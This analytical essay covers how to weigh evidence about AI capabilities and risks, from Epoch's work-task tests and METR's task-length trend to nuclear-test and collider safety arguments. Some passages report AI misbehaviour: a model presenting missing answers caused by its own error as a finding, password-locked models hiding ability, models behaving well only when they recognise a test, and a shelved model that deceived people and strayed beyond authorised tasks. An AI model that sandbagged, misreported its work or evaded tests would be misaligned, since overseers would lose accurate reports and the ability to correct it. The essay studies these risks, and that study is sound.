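The research group Epoch AI took 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and graded AI models by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models in October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if an employee had submitted it.

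In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, when its own limit had caused them.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of AI ability.

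Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, which works best if they all measure much the same thing. A model with a higher overall score can still be worse at a particular skill, as Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. GPT-6 Astra also reached a record 170 on mathematics alone. But on software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167, so someone buying a model for programming would have done better with Fable 5.1.

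The benchmarks in such an index also tend to be ones that a computer can mark. Epoch found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks requiring judgement. Fable 5.1 had many examples to follow when designing a graphic in Epoch's style, but it produced a cluttered chart, whereas Epoch's designer made a simple one. Marcus's prediction fits these results well. He had also expected the best results where answers are easy to check, though most people in the field would have agreed with him.

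The 17-point gap calls for some caution because it comes from only 11 tasks. If the difference between the two models typically varies by 30 points from task to task, the average is uncertain by about 9 points (30/√11), and the gap could be partly luck. If it varies by only 15 points, the uncertainty is under 5 points and luck is unlikely to explain the gap. Epoch's staff also set the standard, and another organisation might care less about chart style.

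Still, interpreting results on Epoch's tasks takes much less theory than interpreting its index, because the tasks are the work that Epoch wants done. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

Buyers can't always tell which benchmarks to trust. Epoch also reviews benchmarks made by others, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report on eight of them. The reviewers verified one, found three flawed, and didn't have enough information to decide on the other four.

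### Sixty failures in a row

A fair success shows that a model can do something at least sometimes, but a failure doesn't show that it can't. Suppose that a model has a chance p of completing a task on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The largest p that is still compatible with the failures, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. For large n it is close to

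p ≈ 3 / n

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 60 failures and no successes, the true rate could still be about 5 percent. That may be harmless in a model that writes letters. But if somebody can try a harmful task 100 times and needs to succeed only once, a 5 percent rate gives a 99.4 percent chance of success. To push the limit down to 0.1 percent, testers would need about 3,000 failures.

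Sixty attempts often provide much less evidence than 60 independent tests would. If testers try six tasks ten times each, and the model repeats the same mistake on every attempt at a task, they have learned about only six tasks. Failing all six is still consistent with a success rate of up to 39 percent on similar tasks, at 95 percent confidence.

The calculation also assumes that the rate stays the same, but it can change with elicitation, which is the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to get a model's best performance. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reported that an OpenAI model solved 17.7 percent of a set of arithmetic problems. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised this to 78.7 percent, an improvement that more attempts with the old prompt would not have revealed.

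A model might also hide an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Someone who tested such a model without the password would have thought it incapable, but the researchers could often restore its full ability by training it on a few good answers. These models had learned a simple rule, and the method might work less well on a model that was trying to deceive its testers.

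Testers who report that "the model can't do it" should usually say that the model didn't do it with the prompts and tools they used. The harder they tried, the stronger the evidence that the model lacks the ability. Suppose a quick test would reveal an ability 30 percent of the time if the model had it, a thorough test would reveal it 90 percent of the time, and neither test gives false positives. Finding nothing would then divide the odds that the model has the ability by about 1.4 for the quick test and by 10 for the thorough one.

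### Extending a curve

Tests measure models that already exist, but governments and companies also want to know what the next ones will do. One way to predict this is to test a series of models and extend the trend in their results.

The most precise curves are the scaling laws, which track a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss fell smoothly as models, data and computing power grew. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula

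loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

where N is the number of adjustable values in the network and D is the number of tokens in its training data. For their own model, with 70 billion values and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives about 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes about 100 times the computing power and lowers the loss to 1.81.

Forecasts of this kind have done well. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss before training finished, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But Kaplan and colleagues had also concluded that developers should spend most of any extra computing power on bigger models. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that training data should grow as fast as model size, and their model beat one four times its size that was trained with about as much computing power. Leading companies now disclose little about the size and data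 of their best models, so outsiders can't check the formula against 2026 models.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody can tell from a loss of 1.81 whether a model can prove a theorem. On a task that involved judging whether a past bet had been wise, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4, which did almost perfectly.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, therefore measured something closer to useful work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks. They then estimated, for each model, how long a task takes a person when the model succeeds at it half the time. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, so the trend predicts

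1 hour × 2^(t / 7)

for the best model t months later. That is about 3.3 hours for February 2026 and 9 hours for December 2026. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours. The model had therefore passed the December figure ten months early. METR had noticed that progress since 2024 looked faster, doubling about every four months, but even that pace gives only 8 hours.

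Progress followed the direction of the trend but was faster, so anyone who dismissed the trend as mere extrapolation and expected a slowdown was further off. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, ranging from 6 to 98 hours, because the model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks. To extend the curve, METR needs longer tasks and has to decide which ones represent a week or a month of work. The estimate is also for tasks that the model completes 50 percent of the time. In the original study, the tasks that a model could complete 80 percent of the time were only about a fifth as long.

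Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index in November. That score was above the trend for reasoning models that preceded GPT-6 Astra.

### Reasoning from the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried instead to forecast from theory when people could build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her model is known as "biological anchors" because it starts from how much computation brains do.

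Cotra took the brain's computation to be roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, with a wide margin of error. A person lives for about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 32, so growing up takes around

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴

operations. That is one estimate of what it might take to train a machine with human abilities. Another counts the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Between these, Cotra put four more estimates, three of them based on how much training neural networks need as they grow. She gave each of the six a weight, then projected when somebody could afford that much computation, allowing for cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets. The result was roughly an even chance by 2050.

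Cotra's highest estimate is 10¹⁷ times the lowest, so the theory didn't narrow the answer much, and the result depended a good deal on the weights given to each estimate. Yudkowsky objected in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the figure for one is almost useless for estimating the other. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training in 2022 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times what a person's brain does while growing up. GPT-4 did not transform the world, which counts against the lowest estimate, but Cotra had given that estimate a weight of only 5 percent.

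Cotra's largest visible error was assuming that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Over the six years from 2020 to 2026, halving every two and a half years reduces the computation needed by a factor of about 5, while halving every eight months reduces it by a factor of about 500. In 2022 Cotra moved her even-odds date earlier, to 2040, partly because of how fast AI was improving.

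Transformative AI, as Cotra defined it, hasn't arrived as of December 2026, so nobody can score her date yet, but 2050 now looks late. METR's curve has been more useful than her forecast because people could check its prediction within a year. But the curve covers the length of software tasks, and anyone who uses it to date an industrial revolution also needs a theory of how task length relates to one, which Cotra was trying to supply.

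### Deciding whether a model is too dangerous

AI companies have to make such judgements before they release a model. They set thresholds of dangerous ability in advance and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. The thresholds usually describe effects in the world, which no test measures directly. ptd (2026), in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra had met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. That means OpenAI judges that the model helps each of its researchers as much as an extra, highly capable research engineer would, relative to a 2024 baseline. Test scores can inform this judgement, but someone still has to decide which scores would indicate that much help.

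In biology, the effect in question is a weapon, and nobody can test for that by letting people try to make one. Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for new kinds. It had already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable public model, had not reached the higher one.

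Developers rely partly on substitutes for laboratory tests, such as asking people to write a plan. In 2025, Anthropic had people write plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with help from Claude Opus 4 and others with only the internet. The plans scored 63 percent on average with the model and 25 percent without it. To conclude that the model made an attack more likely, one has to assume that people with better plans would do better in a laboratory.

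Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues examined that step in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks, such as growing cells, either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not significant, although the models had done very well on written biology tests.

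Too few people finished for the trial to rule out a worrying effect. The 95 percent range for the difference in completion rate runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and a 6-point increase would nearly double the rate. People with AI also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

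The trial's relevance to Mythos 5.2 is limited in other ways. It ended in August 2025, fifteen months before Anthropic released that model. It also tested whether beginners could carry out established procedures, which bears on the lower threshold. The higher threshold concerns new weapons, and the likely danger there is a skilled scientist with a much better adviser. Testing for that danger would require experts, more time and a harmless problem, and the designers would have to argue that this problem was similar enough to the dangerous one.

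In his review of Anthropic's safety report, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model was below the higher threshold but doubted that such tests would reveal a step change in advance. His doubt is reasonable. If abilities grow gradually, a company can test each model, leave a margin and expect the next one to be only a little better. ARC-AGI-3 shows how badly this can fail. Scores rose from under 1 percent in March to 70 percent in November, and nobody could have predicted that from the March score. Abilities in biology may not jump as they did on those games, but nobody has a theory good enough to rule it out.

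A company that can't tell whether a model has reached a capability threshold can still choose which mistake it would rather make. Anthropic hadn't established that Claude Opus 4 had reached the relevant threshold when it released the model in May 2025, but it applied the stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule this out. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar compromise. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but the public gets Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields have to apply for Mythos.

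## Judging claims when the test itself could cause a disaster

A company that releases a faulty AI model can usually withdraw it, repair it and try again, but the physicists who planned the first atomic bomb had to consider a mistake that could have killed everyone. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would heat the air enough to make its nitrogen nuclei fuse. Fusion releases heat, which could make more nuclei fuse, and the reaction might spread through the entire atmosphere.

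Exploding a bomb would settle the question, but too late for anyone to use the answer. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe how the physicists assessed the danger beforehand. Robert Oppenheimer discussed it with the physicist Arthur Compton, and the two concluded that they needed more experiments. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance of a disaster was very low. But nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse when the team exploded the first bomb, in the Trinity test of July 1945.

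Compton seems to have taken the danger seriously. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his view that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, wrote that he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance had been more than about three in a million.

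### More heat lost than gained

In 1946 Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote a secret report on the question. It contains no probability. They compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen would heat the air with the rate at which the hot air would lose energy as X-rays, which escape easily because air is transparent to them. They called the ratio the safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production

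If the factor is above 1, the air cools faster than fusion can heat it, and the fire goes out.

Nobody knew the true rate of fusion, so they assumed a dangerously high one. In their worst case, every collision between two nitrogen nuclei caused a reaction, and each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, all of which stayed in the hot air. Even so, the factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, though it fell as the air got hotter, to only about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees.

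That is a thin margin, but no bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. The hot region would have to be more than 50 metres in radius, or the fast particles from each reaction would escape before giving up their energy. A ball of air that size contains about 2.6 × 10³¹ nuclei. Heating them to 10 million electronvolts, the temperature at which the margin was thinnest, would take about 15,000 megatons, the energy of 750,000 Trinity bombs. According to Wiescher and Langanke, real bombs heat the air to a few million degrees.

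Teller and his colleagues still acknowledged a "distant possibility" that some less simple kind of burning could keep itself going. They wrote that their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support, and they called further work highly desirable.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory did the further work in the early 1950s, when it built an accelerator to measure the fusion of nitrogen and oxygen nuclei. For security reasons, nobody directly told the young physicists who took the measurements what they were for. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. Physicists couldn't safely test the whole claim, but they could test the number it depended on, and it's a pity that they did so only after many bombs had exploded.

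Bethe made a similar argument about the sea in a 1946 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reissued in 2020. He wrote that heat escapes slowly from the Sun because its temperature falls very gradually from centre to surface. A bomb under water might heat a small volume to the temperature of the Sun's centre, but that heat would pass into the cold water around it almost at once. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calculated that the oceans could burn only if they had about 20 times as much heavy hydrogen and were ignited by a bomb of 20 million megatons, about 400,000 times the yield of the largest ever exploded.

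The 1946 report left out one reaction. Neutrons from nuclear explosions turn some of the nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon, and by the 1960s bomb tests had roughly doubled the share of that carbon in the atmosphere. The omission had no bearing on whether the air would burn, but three capable physicists had missed this reaction when they listed what a bomb might do to nitrogen.

### The wrong yield, and the wrong explanation

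In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the laboratory's scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

The usual explanation is that the designers left out a reaction. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. Neutrons turn lithium-6 into tritium, which fuses easily, and the designers supposedly assumed that lithium-7 would do almost nothing. But fast neutrons can also break up lithium-7, producing tritium and a neutron.

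Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, show that this explanation is false. Physicists did know little about lithium-7. A paper published on the day of the test put the probability of one reaction that turns it into tritium at about a seventh of the modern value. But when Los Alamos, where Bates and Chadwick work, recalculated the explosion with modern computer programs, it found that lithium-7 had added little to the yield. Scientists at Livermore got similar results with their own programs. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the original calculations misjudged how materials behave under extreme pressure, but they say the real reason may never be fully understood.

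For decades, people knew the outcome of the Bravo test and had a plausible theory of its cause, but the theory was wrong. An engineer who learned from Bravo to check every nuclear reaction would have been fixing something that hadn't caused the failure.

The yield was also less of a surprise than people usually say. In a radio message eleven days before the test, the designers gave 15 megatons as an upper limit (Kunkle and Ristvet, *Castle Bravo*, 2013). The organisers' policy was to protect people against the highest possible yield and equipment against the most likely one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, kept aircraft far enough away to be safe from an explosion even bigger than 15 megatons, which may have saved lives.

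The precaution didn't protect about 665 islanders, who received too much radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached them even at the predicted yield, because a 7-megaton explosion makes a cloud almost as high and wide as a 15-megaton one. The winds were within about ten degrees of the forecast, which was a normal error. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a US defence agency, so they had some reason to defend the organisers, but they cite documents from the time. The organisers had allowed for a large error in the yield, but they hadn't allowed enough for errors in predicting where the fallout would go.

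The Bravo forecast was wrong by a factor of about 2.3, which is more than the smallest safety factor in the 1946 report, 1.6. That factor alone is therefore not a good reason to think the atmosphere was safe. The full case for safety is much stronger, because the high assumed rate of fusion and the unreachable temperature were separate margins, and an error in one would not have removed the other.

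### One in a billion, if the argument is sound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula. If experts calculate that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion, that is the chance only if their argument is sound. Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not-A) × P(not-A)

where P(X|A) is the chance of the disaster given that the argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. Then

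P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the experts' figure, and 99.9 percent of it comes from the possible flaw.

The table shows how the total depends on the two chances of disaster. In every row, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is sound | Chance of disaster if it is flawed | Total |
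|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a thousand | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a thousand | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in a thousand | about 1 in 10 |

The experts gain almost nothing by refining their estimate of the risk from one in a billion to one in a trillion. They would do better to have someone else check the argument, or find a second, independent argument for safety.

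To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues looked at how often scientists withdraw papers. One analysis of biomedical research estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be withdrawn if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues also divided an argument into its theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations, since each can fail separately. For example, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

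Their example of a faulty model is Castle Bravo, and they attribute the failed forecast to lithium-7, an explanation that Bates and Chadwick later rejected. This mistake doesn't weaken their argument, because the forecast was badly wrong whatever the reason. The lithium-7 explanation is also another example of an error that careful people repeated for years.

Ord and colleagues accept that the hardest number in the formula to estimate is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. A flaw can make an argument worthless without making its conclusion false. For example, an algebra mistake in a proof that a bridge will stand doesn't make the bridge any weaker. The third row of the table shows that this number strongly affects the result.

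### Colliders

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that a collider would make a black hole, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that might turn the Earth into the same kind of matter.

Physicists answered mainly with an outcome. Cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have been hitting the Moon and stars for billions of years, many with far more energy than any collider can supply, and the Moon and stars are still there. But the comparison isn't exact, because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would fly off at high speed, while one made by two beams meeting head-on might move slowly enough for the Earth to capture it. Physicists therefore had to work out what would happen to strangelets made in deep space. One group used a chain of about 30 steps to show that the chance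 of a disaster at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, far higher than the calculated risk.

In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. Nobody can observe that their own planet was destroyed, so even if such disasters were common, everyone alive would be on a planet that had escaped them. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect and got a limit of one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original figure. The safety argument was flawed, as Ord and colleagues warn such arguments often are, but its conclusion held.

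In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would not destroy the Earth. Each argument applies if the one before it is wrong. First, black holes that small should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have made black holes that stopped inside the Earth and did no harm. If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or cosmic rays would already have made black holes that destroyed dense stars astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, the chance of all three being wrong would be one in a million. However, the arguments share some physics, so they aren't fully independent.

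Ord and colleagues still wanted more analysis. They reasoned that destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, so even a generous limit of 1,000 expected deaths allows a risk of only about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent to stay within that limit. They thought nobody had justified so low a figure.

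Physicists might reply that no established theory predicts a disaster, so the chance could be far below 0.15 percent even without the three arguments. That reply is reasonable. However, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. That number is unreasonable, because to justify it Mangano would need to be wrong about such things less than once in 10⁴⁰ times.

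Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do that, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out. They also account for the possibility that their own method is wrong. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that it is and people should accept the experts' one in a billion, the overall estimate is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the experts' figure.

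The Large Hadron Collider has been colliding particles since 2009 without harming anyone, but this is hardly any evidence about a small risk of disaster. If the risk were one in a million per year, the chance of getting through 17 years safely would be 99.998 percent.

### What would count as evidence about AI?

The formula is much less useful for AI. Ord and colleagues designed it for cases in which experts have calculated that a disaster is extremely unlikely, and nobody has done that for a superintelligence. Many researchers put the chance of catastrophe at several percent or more, so a possible flaw in the argument hardly changes the total, as the last row of the table shows. The main disagreement is over the first estimate.

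The investor Marc Andreessen thinks there is nothing to estimate. In Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he asks people who fear that AI will kill everyone, "What is the testable hypothesis?" He complains that they mostly reply that nobody can prove it won't happen. That would be a poor reply, since people could say the same about any technology, however harmless. But Andreessen also asks a good question, which is how anyone would know that we were entering a danger zone.

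But his view also contains a forecast. He argues that AI is mathematics and code, which people build and control, and that it won't want to kill anyone because evolution didn't give it a drive to survive. Nobody has tested that forecast on a system more capable than people. If people must test a forecast before acting on it, they can't use his to justify building such a system.

Researchers can test parts of the pessimists' argument without risking a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the argument into stages and calls for separate evidence for each: an initial failure, its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it, and the loss of any chance of recovery. Experiments on existing models can show that a model pursues the wrong goal when its instructions are badly written, but they don't yield a probability of extinction. Treating the stages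 separately provides some of the testable hypotheses Andreessen asks for. It also requires the pessimists to show why a model that deceives a tester would be able to defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse arguments about AI from a popular podcast. On the risk of extinction, optimists and pessimists disagreed about what would happen and what would cause it, but rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun expects people to develop defences as AI improves, much as they developed spam filters. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks people will get no second chance, and he compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison is too strong, because no law about controlling intelligent systems is as well tested as the conservation of energy.

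### Numbers that nobody can check

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, don't dismiss the risk of human extinction from AI, but they think governments should ignore estimates of its probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that nobody can estimate this probability from past cases, as insurers do for car accidents, because AI has never caused an extinction. There is also no theory of how AI and society will develop that would let researchers calculate it, as astronomers use the laws of motion to calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard probabilities based on it as guesses presented as measurements.

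A good record on ordinary forecasts doesn't help much with rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 50 unlikely events a 1 percent chance, another gives each a 0.1 percent chance, and none of them happens. The Bayes factor in favour of the second forecaster is

0.999⁵⁰ / 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 1.6

so after 50 forecasts there is still little to choose between two people whose estimates differ by a factor of ten.

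Their criticism of the numbers is convincing, but governments still have to choose a policy. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up soon after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that the rubber seals in its booster rockets might fail in cold weather. They had no reliable probability from large trials, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. The essay argues that people must work with rough, disputed estimates whenever doing nothing is also a choice.

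A rough estimate is enough for some decisions. Suppose a safeguard would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe and would cost a thousandth as much as the catastrophe itself. It is worth buying if the risk is above

0.001 / 0.1 = 1 percent

If serious estimates of the risk of a catastrophe run from 0.01 percent to 50 percent, they can't settle whether to buy a safeguard whose break-even point lies within that range. But a safeguard that cuts the risk by a tenth and costs a millionth as much as the catastrophe is worth buying at any risk above 0.001 percent, so everyone whose estimate falls in that range should want it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of roughly this kind, which do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also argue that restricting AI development could make a catastrophe more likely, but that is another forecast about an unprecedented situation, and they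 should trust it no more than the forecasts they criticise.

### The case for acting on theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody designs the goals of a modern AI. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and the resulting goals may differ from the intended ones in ways that don't show until the system has new options. They compare this to people, who evolved a taste for sugar because it came with energy, and then invented sweeteners that have almost none. They think a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would have little reason to keep people alive, and that people couldn't stop it.

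Yudkowsky and Soares answer the demand for a demonstration by arguing that safety measures have to be tested before an AI is able to take over, but have to work after it is able to. Engineers have a similar problem with space probes, which they can test on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch, and many probes have failed. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go.

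The first point is strong and doesn't depend on the rest of their theory. If the first mistake might leave no chance to correct it, a record of correcting other mistakes is poor evidence that people will correct this one. But this shows only that trying is dangerous if their theory is right. The ice cube comparison is weaker, because people have watched many ice cubes melt, while the book's theory of what a superintelligence would want has passed few tests of the kind Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky for in 2021.

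The line between the time before an AI could take over and the time after may also be less sharp than they suggest. An AI might be able to do serious but limited damage years before it could take over, and people could then learn from some failures. If abilities jump suddenly, there may be no such warning. Anyone who thinks a ban is premature is therefore relying on a theory about how fast abilities will grow.

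### Waiting for better evidence

The *International AI Safety Report*, which about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but those that wait for strong evidence may be unprepared for the danger if AI improves quickly.

How bad the dilemma is depends on how long before serious harm the warning signs appear and how long a government takes to respond. Suppose clear signs would appear 18 months before the harm, and a government needs 30 months to pass a law and enforce it. If it waits for the signs, it will be a year late. It could avoid this by detecting the signs earlier or by preparing a law in advance that takes effect only if they appear. AI companies use the second approach in their own policies when they set thresholds for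 dangerous abilities.

Later in 2025, researchers argued about what "evidence-based AI policy" should mean. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned that too high a standard of evidence makes governments neglect some risks altogether. They pointed out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s had called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. They wanted governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requiring companies to document their models and report incidents. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, writing in *Science*, defended evidence-based policy but also wanted governments to help produce evidence, for example by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers who look for faults.

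The two groups therefore agreed on much of what to do first. The tobacco comparison is fair as a warning about motives, but by the 1960s researchers had studied large numbers of smokers who had died, and nobody has comparable data on superintelligence. Reporting rules can produce evidence only about the models that companies have now.

### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

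Both sides can use this outcome. An optimist can correctly say that the tests found a problem, the company acted, and nobody was hurt, while a pessimist can correctly say that a leading company trained a more deceptive model despite having every reason to prevent it. The result counts against anyone who thought that such behaviour was pure speculation, or that no company would delay a product because of it.

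OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. How much its release should reassure people depends partly on how many versions a company tries. Suppose a badly aligned model has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests by luck. If a company trains five such models and releases the first that passes, the chance that one gets through is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent

A developer can reduce this problem by keeping some tests secret from the people who train the models and by finding out why a model failed before training the next one.

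A pass is also weaker evidence of good alignment if the model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a well-aligned model passes 95 percent of the time. If a badly aligned one passes 10 percent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds of good alignment by 9.5. But if the badly aligned model recognises most tests and behaves well in them, it might pass 70 percent of the time, and a pass would then multiply the odds by only about 1.4. More capable models could be better at recognising tests. This is one reason why good behaviour by today's models is weak evidence about much stronger ones, much like the early payments of Yudkowsky's imaginary swindler.

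When a model fails a test, that result may carry over to stronger models better than a pass would. If today's training methods sometimes produce a deceptive model, developers would need a reason to think the same methods won't do so with a larger one. Some failures, though, come from confusion and disappear as models improve. Others, Anthropic argues, may appear only in advanced models, so developers would have to build those models to find them.

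Enrico Fermi faced a similar problem in 1942. He had to run his full-sized nuclear reactor to be sure how it would behave, but a runaway reaction in Chicago would have been a disaster. So a colleague pulled out the last control rod a little at a time. Before each step, Fermi calculated where the neutron count would level off, and he checked that it leveled off there before going further. He also knew that a small share of the neutrons come out seconds late, which would keep the reaction slow if he went only just past the critical point.

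AI developers can also go in small steps, but they have no formula for predicting the next result and don't know where the critical point is. They could still write down, before training each model, how often they expect it to deceive people in a fixed set of tests. If the model deceived people much more often than forecast, they would have reason to stop and find out why, as Fermi would have if the count had kept rising.
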